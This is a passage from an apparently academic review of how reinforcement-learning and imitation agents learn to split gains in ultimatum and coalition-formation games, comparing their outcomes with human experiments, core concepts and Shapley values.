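The responder can usually hold out longer because it gains proportionally much more from getting half the surplus instead of a low offer than the proposer gains from giving a low offer instead of half. As the low offer gets closer to half, this advantage shrinks and even splits become less common. After enough trials, Q-learners' scores reflect similar trade-offs, although the learners don't calculate these gains.

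A responder can also refuse once and go back to accepting if the offer doesn't rise. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a low offer of 0.2, this is worthwhile if there is at least a 7% chance that the proposer permanently raises its offer. Far-sighted responders therefore have a reason to keep testing a proposer that usually doesn't raise its offer.

Zheng and colleagues compare their agents with people because the agents would refuse offers below 20% about 80% of the time. That figure comes from runs with different low offers, not from responders that each faced a range of offers. The agents also learned to refuse over thousands of rounds with one partner, whereas people refuse low offers from strangers in a single game.

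### The learning rule or the repeated partner?

In their 2026 review, Zheng and colleagues conclude from work of this kind that agents' own incentives are enough to produce fairness, without outside causes such as reputation or population structure. The Q-learners receive no reward for equality, but each one also meets the same partner in every round, which is a condition of the game rather than part of the learning rule.

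Suppose instead that a responder met a new proposer in every round, and that nobody knew how others had behaved before. In a large population, the responder's choice would not affect the value of its next meeting, so accepting an offer of 0.2 would leave it better off than refusing, at any discount factor. A refusal might teach that proposer to offer more, but almost all the benefit would go to other responders. Many copying models assume such encounters, including the one in *Evolution of fairness in the one-shot anonymous Ultimatum Game*, by Rand, Tarnita and colleagues. These models differ from the Q-learners in both the learning rule and the repetition, so comparing their results cannot isolate the effect of either.

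The checks in *Decoding fairness* don't separate the two. Even splits remained common whether agents had fixed roles or received them at random, but the same two agents kept playing each other. Zheng and colleagues also arranged 50 agents in a line, where each bargained with its two nearest neighbours, and found even splits more than 80% of the time. Each agent kept a separate table of scores for each neighbour, so the line amounted to several repeated two-player games.

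Repetition alone doesn't produce even splits either. Zhong's agents without memory also met the same partner every time, and their offers fell below 16%. Q-learners with a memory but a discount factor of 0.1 settled on low offers too. In the copying model by Mandal and colleagues, longer games made fair play less common, though that model differs from the Q-learning study in too many other ways to isolate the effect of the learning rule. These results suggest that even splits arise when a responder can influence what the same proposer does later and its learning rule gives that influence enough weight.

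The available choices also matter. Q-learners could demand only the low share or exactly half. If a responder already receives 0.4 and the discount factor is 0.9, holding out for half is worthwhile only if the proposer concedes within two rounds. Pairs with a wider range of offers might therefore settle before reaching an even split. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge the small number of options as a limitation and suggest using deep reinforcement learning to allow any offer.

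Low offers also need not leave either agent worse off overall when the agents alternate roles. If both always offer 0.3 and accept it, each gets 0.7 in one round and 0.3 in the next, an average of 0.5. Even splits would give them the same average, and any refusal while they learned to split evenly would reduce both agents' rewards. The agents learn to refuse anyway because they score each role separately. In the simulations with fixed roles, low offers do leave one agent permanently worse off.

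The review is more cautious in its final pages, where it acknowledges that other models of adaptive behaviour may produce similar patterns. It adds that researchers have not sufficiently tested the principles of reinforcement learning against human decisions, and that the field needs systematic comparisons between learning rules.

### Changing the rule within one game

*Modeling Sequential Bargaining Game Agents towards Human-like Behaviors* (Kawai, Koyama and Takadama, 2005) compared two kinds of reward learning in the same game. Two agents took turns proposing how to divide 10 units, for up to six proposals. If no proposal was accepted, both got nothing. There was no penalty for waiting, so a fully rational agent making the last proposal would get 9 units.

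Q-learners divided the surplus about equally on average and typically took two proposals to agree. Agents that used Roth and Erev's rule, with the experimentation and forgetting described earlier, agreed on the first proposal and split the surplus about 6 to 4 on average. The split varied widely between runs. In five of the ten, the agent that proposed first received 5.2, 7.8, 7.7, 7.1 and 2.0 units. Kawai and colleagues explain that these agents settled too early on whichever action happened to earn a high reward. Making the initial propensities 100 times as strong, to slow learning, didn't solve the problem.

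Kawai and colleagues also had ten pairs of graduate students play the game 20 times for a share of 3,000 yen. Most pairs came close to an even split, so the Q-learners resembled people more than the other agents did. But the Q-learners ended up scoring the possible actions similarly, and they chose similarly scored actions with similar probabilities, so their choices remained highly random. Offers picked at random between 1 and 9 also average 5, so an average near an even split is weak evidence that the agents had learned to divide the surplus equally, even though it was consistent across runs. The students needed fewer proposals as they gained experience, but neither kind of agent did.

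A study by Wu and colleagues (2025), as described in a review by Zheng and colleagues, compares copying with reinforcement more directly. Agents on a two-dimensional grid used Q-learning to raise, lower or keep their current offer and threshold. They became fairer than agents that copied their neighbours. Fairness increased when the two factors that set the size of the adjustments were out of balance, and it was generally higher when agents valued past experience and future rewards.

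Because both kinds of agents bargained on a grid, repeated contact with the same neighbours can't easily explain the difference. This comparison is therefore better evidence for an effect of the learning rule than a comparison with one-off encounters. But the Q-learners also changed their offers in steps, whereas agents that copy usually adopt another agent's offer and threshold unchanged. These steps could explain part of the difference, especially since their relative size affected fairness. Copying can also lead to nearly even splits on a grid, as Szolnoki and colleagues found when agents had many possible offers, so the size of any advantage for Q-learning probably depends on which version of copying it is compared with.

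## What happens when one proposer faces several responders?

In the learning models so far, a single responder could block a deal by refusing. When a group of responders votes, one who refuses may be outvoted, so the offers that agents learn to make also depend on how many votes a proposal needs.

Santos, Santos and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary dynamics of group fairness*, extended the ultimatum game to groups in this way. In their multiplayer ultimatum game, one member of a group of *N* proposes a total offer *p* to the other $N-1$ members. Each responder votes for or against it, and the proposal passes if at least *M* of them vote for it. The proposer then keeps the rest, and the responders share the total offer equally:

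$$\Pi_P = 1-p, \qquad \Pi_R = \frac{p}{N-1}.$$

If the proposal fails, everyone gets nothing. In a group of $N$, an equal split requires the proposer to offer the responders a total of $1 - 1/N$. In a group of five, this total is 0.8, and everyone gets 0.2. Fully rational agents would offer and accept as little as possible, regardless of the group size and how many votes the proposal needs.

Suppose the four responders in a group of five have acceptance thresholds of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 for the total offer. A proposal that needs *M* votes passes if it reaches the *M*-th lowest threshold.

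| Votes required | Lowest total offer that passes | Each responder gets | Proposer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.40 |

Proposers usually don't know the responders' thresholds. A higher offer is more likely to pass but leaves the proposer with less. Before agents have learned anything, each threshold might be equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. In that case, if all four responders must accept, for example, an offer of $p$ passes with probability $p^4$, and the proposer's average payoff, $(1-p)p^4$, is highest at $p = 0.8$.

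| Votes required | Best total offer | Chance that it passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.51 | 71% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 59% |
| 4 | 0.80 | 41% |

A stricter rule therefore raises offers but also makes more proposals fail. Santos and Bloembergen (2019), in *Fairness in multiplayer Ultimatum Games through moderate Responder selection*, found a similar trade-off when they varied which responders decided. Offers stayed unfair when the least demanding responders were selected, while selecting the most demanding ones led to frequent rejections that left everyone worse off. Selecting moderate responders produced the fairest results.

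The effect of group size depends on the voting rule. With a single responder, the best offer in this calculation is 0.5. With nine responders, it falls to 0.23 if one vote is enough and rises to 0.90 if all nine must accept.

### Learning to offer more to a stricter group

*Learning to be Fair in Multiplayer Ultimatum Games* (Santos et al., 2016) found the same pattern in simulated agents that learned from their own rewards. The 50 agents played in randomly drawn groups and learned by Roth and Erev's rule. As groups grew, offers fell when one responder's acceptance was enough and rose when every responder had to accept. Average thresholds rose towards 0.5 with group size.

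Santos and colleagues conclude that agents can learn to be fair in suitable groups, but a threshold near 0.5 is weak evidence that responders have learned to demand that much, because thresholds picked at random also average 0.5. Their own explanation is that responders in large groups have less reason to learn low thresholds, since each gets only a small part of the offer. For example, a total offer of 0.45 split among nine responders gives each only 0.05.

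A responder's vote also rarely decides the outcome in a large group. If nine responders each accept half the time and all must accept, one responder's vote matters only when the other eight accept, which happens on average once in 256 rounds. The proposer keeps 0.55 of the surplus whenever an offer of 0.45 passes, so it has a much stronger incentive to adjust than a responder does. Roth and Erev's two-player simulations had a similar imbalance, and larger groups make it more extreme.

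The agents also chose an offer and a threshold as a pair, and each payoff strengthened both, so a threshold could become more common because it happened to be paired with a profitable offer.

### How many refusals make high offers pay

Santos and colleagues found in their original model that stricter voting rules also raised offers among agents that copy successful peers. They report that errors in copying could make outcomes even fairer.

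*Evolution of Collective Fairness in Hybrid Populations of Humans and Agents* (Santos, Pacheco and colleagues, 2019) helps explain the effect with a simpler model. In it, 100 agents played in groups of ten, with total offers of either 0.6 or 0.1. Some agents offered 0.6 and refused 0.1, some offered 0.6 and accepted anything, and the rest offered 0.1 and accepted anything. With lenient voting rules, nearly all agents ended up making and accepting low offers. High offers became much more common only when eight or all nine responders had to accept.

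A high offer always passes and leaves the proposer with 0.4, while a low offer leaves 0.9 if it passes. The high offer earns more on average if low offers pass less than 44% of the time. The voting rule strongly affects how many responders must be rejecters, who refuse low offers, to bring the pass rate below that level.

| Votes required out of nine | Share of rejecters above which high offers pay |
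|---|---|
| 1 | 94% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 8 | 20% |
| 9 | 9% |

In a population of 100, random changes of strategy could plausibly produce nine rejecters but are unlikely to produce 52. A rejecter also loses only its own share of a low offer, about 0.01, and only when its vote decides the outcome.

The model leaves out agents that make low offers but reject them from others. Every agent that rejects low offers therefore makes high ones, which may help high offers spread. Santos and colleagues also tested fixed agents that always offered 0.6 and rejected offers of 0.1. When five votes were enough, making 10% of the population fixed agents raised the share using this strategy to more than 80% in the long run.

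They also asked 400 people online to state an offer and a threshold, with 100 people for each combination of group size and voting rule. In groups of five, the average total offer was 0.28 when one vote was enough and 0.33 when everyone had to accept. In groups of ten, the averages were 0.27 and 0.35. Like the simulated agents, people offered more when everyone had to accept, but their offers were still far from an equal split. In a group of ten, a proposer who offers 0.35 keeps 0.65, and each responder gets about 0.04.

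### Meeting the same responders in many groups

A single rejecter has more influence on a proposer if it belongs to many of the proposer's groups. Santos, Pacheco and colleagues studied this in *Structural power and the evolution of collective fairness in social networks* (2017) by linking agents in a network. Each agent and its neighbours formed a group, and agents copied successful neighbours. They defined the structural power of agent A over agent B as the share of B's groups that also include A.

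Suppose B has six neighbours, so it plays in seven groups. If A is one of these neighbours and shares none of the other five with B, A belongs to two of B's groups. If they share four neighbours, A belongs to six of B's groups and can vote on most of B's proposals. If everyone must accept, A can then block most of B's low offers alone.

Offers and thresholds were higher in networks with more structural power. Stricter voting rules also raised offers much more when agents sat in a ring and shared many neighbours than when they mixed freely. Santos and colleagues tested whether closed triangles of neighbours explained the result by rewiring a network that had almost none. Offers and thresholds still rose with structural power. As with the Q-learners that kept the same partner, refusals were more effective when they repeatedly affected the same proposer.

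Offers and earnings also depend on which agents propose. In *Evolution of collective fairness in complex networks through degree-based role assignment*, Teixeira, Santos and colleagues (2021) used networks in which a few agents had many neighbours and most had few. Responders judged their own share rather than the total offer. Offers were highest when the agents with the fewest neighbours usually proposed. When the best-connected agents usually proposed, they earned about five times as much per game as poorly connected agents if 10% of responders had to accept, and about three times as much if 90% had to.

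### Outvoted responders still get paid

A responder's vote affects its payoff only by helping to decide whether the proposal passes. If it passes, responders who voted against it get the same share as those who voted for it. In the group with thresholds of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, a total offer of 0.1 passes if only one vote in favor is needed. The other three responders vote against it, but all four get 0.025.

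The proposer also can't keep more by excluding a responder whose vote it doesn't need, because the total offer must be shared equally among all responders. The size of offers in this game therefore isn't evidence of whether learning agents would exclude anyone. In Baron and Ferejohn's legislature, by contrast, the proposer sets each member's share separately and gives nothing to those whose votes it doesn't need. Vote records alone would not distinguish the two cases, whether the voters are simple learning agents or language models.

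### Favouring one of two responders

In *Evolution of favoritism and group fairness in a co-evolving three-person ultimatum game* (Takesue, Ozawa and Morikawa, 2017), the proposer can offer different amounts to two responders. In the main version, the proposal passes if at least one responder accepts, and both responders then receive what the proposer offered them.

Suppose both responders accept any offer of 0.2 or more. The proposer keeps 0.8 if it offers 0.2 to one and nothing to the other, but only 0.6 if it offers 0.2 to both. The second responder's consent adds nothing to the surplus or to the chance of a deal, so by the exclusion inequality the proposer does better by offering that responder nothing. That responder is formally part of the deal but gets no more than an excluded party would.

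In simulations of 1,000 networked agents, each agent had a type, represented by a position on a circle. Proposers had one offer for the responder whose type was closer to their own and another for the more distant one. Agents copied types and strategies together, with small errors, from neighbours who earned more.

When agents rarely changed partners, proposers consistently offered more to the responder of a similar type. Types make this favouritism last. If proposers favoured a random responder in each game, the differences would average out. Similar agents probably benefited because types and strategies spread together, so proposers that favoured their own type often favoured agents with the same strategy.

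Weak selection, which adds noise to copying and raises offers in some two-player models, did not remove favouritism. Without partner switching, the average offer to the favoured responder exceeded 0.3 when selection was extremely weak, but the other responder still got less.

### What partner switching changes

Takesue and colleagues also let agents replace their partners. From time to time, a randomly chosen agent played several games, cut its links to both partners from the game in which it had earned the least, and linked to two random agents instead. A proposer that gives one responder very little is therefore likely to lose partners. With fewer partners, it plays fewer games and earns less in total, so other agents are less likely to copy it.

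As switching became more common, offers to the favoured responder fell and offers to the other rose. At first, proposers could treat the two more equally without giving up more of the surplus. The favoured responder's vote also became less important, because the other responder accepted more often. At a medium selection strength, when 5% of events were partner switches and the rest were opportunities to copy, cases in which only the favoured responder accepted were 13.7 times as common as cases in which only the other did. When 40% of events were switches, the ratio fell to 1.8.

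With still more switching, both offers rose until the three agents divided the surplus roughly equally. Proposers have little reason to offer much more. Once the two offers add up to more than two thirds of the surplus, an agent usually earns least in games where it is the proposer. Responders are then less likely to cut links to generous proposers, so even higher offers would not help proposers keep more partners.

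Refusals matter less here than in most of the two-player models. When switching was fairly rare, responders with high thresholds tended to have fewer partners, and average thresholds fell. When switching was frequent, thresholds had almost no effect on the number of partners and drifted below the offers. Proposers became generous mainly because greedy ones lost partners.

When both responders had to accept, the proposer didn't favour one over the other, even without partner switching, because it needed both votes. But equal treatment didn't guarantee the responders a large share. As in the main version, the three agents reached a roughly equal split only when partner switching was frequent enough.

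Switching partners is unusually easy in this model because agents find new ones immediately and without penalty. Limiting the number of games an agent could play made fair offers harder to sustain, since extra partners were then worth less. Takesue and colleagues tested only one learning rule, copying, and suggest checking whether the results hold under others.

*Fairness in Multi-Proposer-Multi-Responder Ultimatum Game* (Krakovská, Hanel and Broom, 2024) analyses a one-off game in which proposers compete with each other, as do responders. For very large numbers of players, it suggests two possible fair thresholds, 31.8% and 36.8% of the surplus.

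## Which coalitions do reward-trained agents form, and how do they share the gains?

When agents can choose their partners, they have to learn whom to include as well as how much to offer. Agents trained on their own rewards have become fairly good at both, and in some experiments their average earnings come close to the Shapley value. But many of their deals leave some agent with nothing, which the averages don't show when a different agent loses out each time.

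### Pairs among three players

*A Model of Human Behavior in Coalition Formation Games* (Chavez and Kimbrough, 2004) studied some of the simplest learners of this kind. Any two of three players, A, B and C, could form a pair and divide its points. All three together earned nothing, so every deal left one player out. In the first of five games, A and B were worth 95 points as a pair, A and C 90, and B and C 65.

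Each agent keeps an estimate of what it can get from a deal with each partner. After each game, it moves the estimate a fifth of the way towards what it got, like a Q-learner with a learning rate of 0.2 that gives no weight to later rewards. If A expects 50 from B and gets 60, its estimate rises to 52.

A randomly chosen agent picks a partner and makes the first offer. It proposes to keep what it expects to get from that partner and offers the rest. The partner accepts if the offer is at least as much as it expects, and otherwise makes the next offer. Greedy agents always approach the partner from which they expect the most. Matching agents choose between partners with probabilities proportional to what they expect from each.

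An agent that joins a deal always gets at least what it expected from that partner, so its estimates can fall only after games in which it gets nothing from a partner. These agents therefore learn to ask for less mainly by being left out of deals.

Game theory gives each player in such a game a quota, a price that is the same whichever partner the player joins. The quotas of any two players add up to what they are worth as a pair:

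$$\omega_A + \omega_B = 95, \qquad \omega_A + \omega_C = 90, \qquad \omega_B + \omega_C = 65.$$

This gives A a quota of 60, B 35 and C 30. If A and B form a pair and split their earnings this way, C can offer A 61 to switch, but C would then keep only 29. B could respond by offering C its full 30 and still keep 35. In all five games, the three quotas add up to more than the best pair can earn (125 against 95 in the first game), so the core is empty and a rival offer can upset any deal. Even so, each player can have a standard share that it receives for joining a pair.

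Chavez and Kimbrough compared their agents with 48 male students who had played these games in an experiment by Kahan and Rapoport (1974). The table shows the quotas, what the students earned on average when they were in a deal, and how often A and C got into one.

| Value of AB, AC, BC | Quotas of A, B, C | Students' average in a deal | Deals that include A | Deals that include C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
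| 95, 90, 65 | 60, 35, 30 | 57, 39, 30 | 88% | 42% |
| 115, 90, 85 | 60, 55, 30 | 63, 54, 27 | 69% | 48% |
| 95, 88, 81 | 51, 44, 37 | 54, 43, 35 | 69% | 65% |
| 106, 86, 66 | 63, 43, 23 | 62, 45, 19 | 88% | 27% |
| 118, 84, 50 | 76, 42, 8 | 72, 46, 18 | 100% | 13% |

In the last game, C earned 18 points when included, more than twice its quota. But it was in only 6 of the 48 deals, so it averaged little more than 2 points per game. Players in C's position may have been left out because they demanded too much, although six deals are too few to be sure.

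Over 1,000 games, the greedy agents' earnings in deals approached the quotas. Their average earnings had a correlation of 0.98 with the students', and the matching agents' had a correlation of 0.96. But the quotas alone, with no learning, also have a correlation of 0.98 with the students' averages, so these results are weaker evidence about human learning than they seem. The agents also needed up to a few hundred games, while each group of students played each game only four times and made offers close to the quotas from the start.

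The agents' shares were close to the students', but the agents differed more in which player they left out with nothing. They included A less often than the students did and C more often. At the quotas, A earns 60 with either partner, so it has no reason to prefer B. But in all five games, the students formed the most valuable pair, A and B, more often than any other pair.

### Learning what partners can do

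Those agents knew what every pair was worth. Chalkiadakis's 2007 thesis, *A Bayesian Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning and Coalition Formation under Uncertainty*, studies agents that have to learn how capable the others are. Each agent assigns a probability to every level of ability another agent might have, and updates these probabilities when it sees how well its coalition performs.

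In one set of simulations, five or ten agents formed companies to bid for software projects. Each agent was an interface designer, a programmer or a systems engineer, whose quality ranged from bad to expert. Agents knew each other's professions but not each other's quality, and they saw only their own company's results.

An agent in this position has to decide when to give up a reliable partner to try an unknown one. Suppose its best known deal is worth 10, and a deal with a new partner is worth 16 if the partner is an expert and 0 otherwise, with equal probability. The new deal is worth 8 on average, so a short-sighted agent keeps its current partner. But trying the new partner also has a 50% chance of revealing a deal worth 6 more than the current one, which adds 3 to the value of trying. The total is 11, so the agent should try the new partner.

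Chalkiadakis found that agents adding this value of information performed well in various settings. The main measure was the total reward that coalitions earned over time, so the result concerns how well agents choose partners, not how equally they share.

Good coalitions can also be hard to build one step at a time. In the software simulations, a member of a two-agent company could expect no more than it would earn alone, and less if both had the same profession. Larger companies with a good mix of skills could earn much more, but an agent that considers only the next deal has no reason to form the pair that could grow into one.

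### When bargaining reaches the core

Agents that are unsure of each other's abilities can disagree about what a coalition is worth. Chalkiadakis therefore defines a Bayesian core that depends on the agents' beliefs. An outcome is in the weakest version of this core if no group of agents all expect to earn more from some other deal among themselves.

The thesis also describes a bargaining process that leads to an outcome in the Bayesian core if the core is not empty. In each round, one randomly chosen agent may ask for a different share or propose to join another coalition. It asks for the most it thinks the affected members would accept, and the change takes effect only if they all agree. Agents also experiment occasionally.

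This guarantee covers only stability under the agents' current beliefs, which stay fixed during each negotiation and may be wrong. For example, if every company underestimates an expert programmer, none hires the programmer, so none observes the programmer's work and corrects the mistake. Chalkiadakis points out that agents that always negotiate until they reach a stable outcome may rarely explore other coalitions. Agents that make only one proposal before acting may explore more.

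Even this limited guarantee does not hold for neural networks that learn from their own rewards. Bachrach and colleagues note that such agents may not converge to a Nash equilibrium in a game with several players and may cycle through strategies during training.

The Bayesian core can also be empty. Chalkiadakis proves this by noting that if every agent knows everyone's true abilities, the Bayesian core is the same as the ordinary core, which is empty in some games. One example is the game with three delivery firms that save 100 together and 80 in any pair, so learning agents in their position would have no stable outcome to find.

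The agents may still reach a deal in such a game, but the bargaining has to end for some reason other than the deal's stability. In Okada's game and in Chavez and Kimbrough's model, the first accepted offer is final. In Chalkiadakis's software simulations, full negotiations ended after 50 rounds. So a researcher who sees agents settle on a deal can't conclude that it is in the core, or even that there is a core.

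### Five agents and a quota

Bachrach and colleagues trained neural networks on a larger game in 2020. Each of five agents had a weight, usually close to 6, and a team needed a total weight of at least 15 to earn a fixed reward. A team usually needed three agents, and sometimes only two. Only one team could form, and the agents outside it got nothing.

Once a team reaches the quota, adding another member doesn't increase the reward. By the exclusion inequality, a proposer maximizing its own share should leave out anyone it doesn't need, however little that agent would accept.

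The agents bargained under two protocols. The first, Propose-Accept, worked much like Okada's game, except that after each refusal the game had a fixed chance of ending and leaving everyone with nothing.

In the second protocol, Team Patches, the agents moved around a 15-by-15 grid. To join a team, an agent walked onto a coloured patch and set the smallest share of the reward it would take. A deal took effect as soon as the agents on one patch had enough weight and their demands added up to no more than the reward. If no deal took effect within 100 steps, everyone got nothing. Agents made no explicit offers, so they had to adjust their demands to whoever stood beside them.

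For Propose-Accept, Bachrach and colleagues trained the agents for 500,000 games on 150 sets of weights and tested them on 50 new sets. The agents could see everyone's weight and the quota. Each agent learned only from its own reward, with no human examples and no reward for fairness.

The researchers then replaced one of the five agents with one of two scripted bots. One bot was programmed to seek a share proportional to its weight within the team, and the other used Shapley values instead of weights. The trained agents averaged 0.203 of the reward, compared with 0.178 for the weight bot and 0.185 for the Shapley bot. Bachrach and colleagues report a 10% advantage over the weight bot, but 0.203 is 14% more than 0.178 and about 10% more than the Shapley bot's 0.185. The 0.203 can't be quite right either, because five agents sharing one reward can't average more than 0.2.

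These bots were also fairly easy to beat. They accepted an offer that exactly met their standard only half the time. As proposers, they picked at random from all the teams that would reach the quota. When any three agents can reach it, 5 of the 11 teams a bot can choose include somebody it doesn't need. Bachrach and colleagues acknowledge that a carefully designed bot might do better than their agents.

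### Fair on average, unequal in each deal

For each of 20 sets of weights, Bachrach and colleagues compared each trained agent's share of the reward, averaged over thousands of games, with its Shapley value. In their plots, most of the results lie close to the line of perfect agreement under both protocols, but the researchers don't quantify how closely the two match.

The Shapley value is an average, so this result can hold even if every deal excludes several agents. Bachrach and colleagues illustrate Team Patches with an example in which five agents have weights of 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and the reward is 7 units. The agents with weights 7 and 8 form a team and take 3 and 4 units respectively. The table compares this deal with the Shapley values for the same weights.

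| Agent's weight | Shapley value | Share in the example deal |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.07 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 0.23 | 0.57 |
| 9 | 0.32 | 0 |

The agent with the strongest position gets nothing in this deal. It could still average 0.32, but only over many games, and only if it joined most teams and did well in them.

The agents' shares matched their Shapley values least well when some agents were much stronger or weaker than the rest. Strong agents still earned more than weak ones, but the gap was smaller than the gap between their Shapley values. The match improved when Bachrach and colleagues made the weights more similar and included games in which all agents had equal power. This improvement is weak evidence that the agents had learned to share by contribution. With equal power, every agent's Shapley value is 0.2, and agents that picked partners at random would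 also average 0.2, however they split the reward.

Fully rational agents come close to the Shapley value too. Bachrach and colleagues worked out the equilibrium for a game with two agents of weight 0.4, three of weight 0.2 and a quota of 1. With ten rounds of bargaining, each large agent can expect 0.315 of the reward, compared with a Shapley value of 0.300, and each small agent can expect 0.124, compared with 0.133. But if the agents reached the final round, the proposer would keep 18 of the 20 units, give two partners one unit each, and leave the other two with nothing.

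A match with the Shapley value therefore does not show that agents care about fairness. The match also depends on the rules. If the same agents had only one round, each large agent could expect 0.22 and each small one 0.19, much further from the Shapley values.

### Why the match is imperfect

Bachrach and colleagues tested whether the deviations arose because the networks couldn't estimate how strong each agent's position was. They trained a smaller network to predict Shapley values from the weights and the quota, and its predictions were very accurate. They then gave the bargaining agents everyone's Shapley value as an extra input, but the same pattern of deviations remained.

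The agents' deviations therefore don't seem to come from misjudging their positions. Each agent was maximizing its own reward, not trying to match a formula, while the others kept learning. Bachrach and colleagues can't say whether the agents failed to find the best strategy or settled on a different outcome because the others kept changing.

In Team Patches, shares also depended on where agents started. Bachrach and colleagues placed the agent with the greatest weight at different distances from the nearest of two patches, while the others always started fairly close to one. When the strongest agent started closest, it could begin bargaining before the others and earned a large share. Its share fell significantly as its starting distance increased, because the weaker agents had time to form a team without it.

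The agent's weight and Shapley value were the same in every case. A list of what each coalition is worth can't capture this disadvantage. Software agents that respond slowly or hear about a deal late could lose out in the same way.

### Delivery firms that must split equally

In the quota game, a team earned either the whole reward or nothing. Mak, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Coalitional Bargaining via Reinforcement Learning*, studied delivery firms whose savings depended on which firms took part. Each of three firms had a depot and three customers in random locations. The firms bargained for up to ten rounds under Okada's rules, with the simplification that any coalition that formed had to divide its savings equally.

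The agents saw the locations of all depots and customers, but nobody told them what a coalition would save, so they had to learn to recognise good partners from the locations. Mak and colleagues counted a proposal as correct if it named the coalition that would give the proposer the most. When members split the savings equally, this is the coalition that saves the most per member.

The trained agents proposed the correct coalition 79% of the time. On average, the coalitions they proposed were worth 4.2% less than the correct one, so most mistakes were probably between coalitions of similar value.

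The three agents could easily have learned to always propose the grand coalition and accept every offer, since doing so gets them a deal every time, and often the best one. They would then have had little reason to look for cases in which a pair would earn more each. Mak and colleagues prevented this by adding a bonus for keeping choices random, which they reduced during training but never removed.

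Without the bonus, the agents would have looked very inclusive, but because they had explored too little, not because they tended to avoid excluding others. A three-way deal between trained agents is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether they ever learned what they could earn as a pair.

Imposing equal splits also changes whom it pays to exclude. If all three firms save 1 and a pair saves *v*, a firm does better in the pair when

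$$\frac{v}{2} > \frac{1}{3}, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad v > \frac{2}{3}.$$

The third firm must therefore add at least a third of the total to be worth including. It can't make up for a smaller contribution by accepting a smaller share. As in Okada and Riedl's experiment with people, a standard that protects the members of a deal can keep others out.

### Delivery firms that set their own shares

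In *Fair Collaborative Vehicle Routing*, Mak and colleagues removed the requirement to split the gains equally. A proposer now chose its partners and the percentage each would get. The discount factor was 0.95, so each round of delay reduced the value of a payoff by 5%.

Mak and colleagues first trained a network on a million examples to estimate what a coalition would earn. The bargaining agents started from this network and then learned from their own rewards. The training method judged each response by comparing its result with what the agent could have expected from the other response. They also started training games at randomly chosen rounds, because agents that usually agreed at once would otherwise have forgotten how to bargain in later rounds.

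At first, proposers claimed up to 90% of the savings, and responders sometimes accepted. Responders then learned to refuse more often because they might get to propose in the next round. After about 300 training periods, the agents usually agreed quickly, but the shares were still unequal.

In the second phase, responders learned that they did better by refusing and making counter-offers, and proposers raised their offers. By the third phase, splits were close to equal, and the agents agreed after an average of 1.03 rounds. These responders could gain by refusing, as could the Q-learners that gave weight to later rewards.

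Patient, self-interested agents would also choose nearly equal splits if all three firms were alike and any two of them saved much less than all three together. With a discount factor of 0.95, a rational proposer in Okada's game would then offer each of the other two 0.32 and keep 0.37.

| Agents | Correct coalition | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Trained agents | 77% | 3.9% |
| Trained agents, up to 30 rounds | 76% | 4.1% |
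| Trained agents, no cost of waiting | 68% | 6.1% |
| Bot that always includes everyone | 62% | 8% |
| Random bot | 25% | 32% |

The bot that always included everyone was correct 62% of the time, so by this measure leaving somebody out was better in the other 38% of cases. The trained agents learned to do this to some extent. When they excluded firm 1, for example, that firm would usually have contributed little.

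Agents did worse when waiting carried no penalty, although they still split the savings about equally. Mak and colleagues suspect that without discounting, rewards varied too much for the agents to learn from them reliably.

The agents' earnings were also related to the firms' Shapley values, with an $R^2$ of 0.76, where 1 would be a perfect match. Mak and colleagues report an average absolute error of 0.01 and an average squared error of 0.08. One of these figures is probably wrong, because the average squared error can exceed the average absolute error only if some errors are greater than 1, and savings in this game are usually smaller than that.

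Mak and colleagues conclude that the agents agree to fair outcomes, but that conclusion depends on what happens to the weakest firm. In their example, three firms save 0.88 together, and firms 1 and 2 save 0.76 as a pair. The table compares four ways to divide the savings.

| Division | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Firm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split among all three | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Equal split between firms 1 and 2 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0 |
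| Very patient rational firms | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Shapley value | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.08 |

Mak and colleagues treat the split between firms 1 and 2 as the correct result. This split gives the two firms amounts fairly close to their Shapley values, and firm 3 gets only 0.08 less than its own. Across many such cases, the correlation with the Shapley value would be strong even if the weakest firm always got nothing. Some of the correlation may also come from differences in total savings, since every firm tends to earn more when there is more to share.

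The example also shows a problem with the measure of correct coalitions. Very patient rational firms would include firm 3 without leaving the other two worse off, but an agent that proposed this deal would count as mistaken. The 77% figure therefore measures how often agents found the best coalition for equal splits, which isn't always the best one when shares are flexible.

The practical advantage of these agents is speed. They settled 512 cases in 3 seconds, 88% less time than calculating Shapley values for the same cases, because they didn't need to work out what every coalition would save. But both vehicle-routing studies covered only three firms, and Mak and colleagues leave larger groups to future work.

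### Related work since 2025

The agents in these studies were fairly small networks that learned one kind of game. Several later papers also study coalitions and learning but address somewhat different problems.

*Nucleolus Credit Assignment for Effective Coalitions in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the nucleolus to divide credit among a team of agents with a shared reward. The nucleolus is a division that makes the largest complaint of any coalition as small as possible. A coalition's complaint is what it could earn separately minus what its members get. The algorithm assigns the credit without bargaining among the agents, so it is closer to a designer dividing rewards to keep a team together than to firms negotiating for themselves.

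*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) draws the same connection more generally. It describes the core in terms of what each agent could insist on and the Shapley value in terms of what each contributed. It measures a coalition's value as the reward its members can earn while the agents outside it are frozen and can't react. Unlike Shapley's definition, this measure ignores threats such as a price war by an excluded delivery firm, so it can make the remaining pair look more profitable than it would be.

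*Offline Learning of Nash Stable Coalition Structures with Possibly Overlapping Coalitions* (2026) uses records of past coalitions to learn an arrangement that no agent would want to leave on its own. The core, by contrast, considers whether groups would want to leave together. Agents can belong to several coalitions at once. For each pair of agents, working together gives both the same fixed gain, so they have no shares to negotiate.

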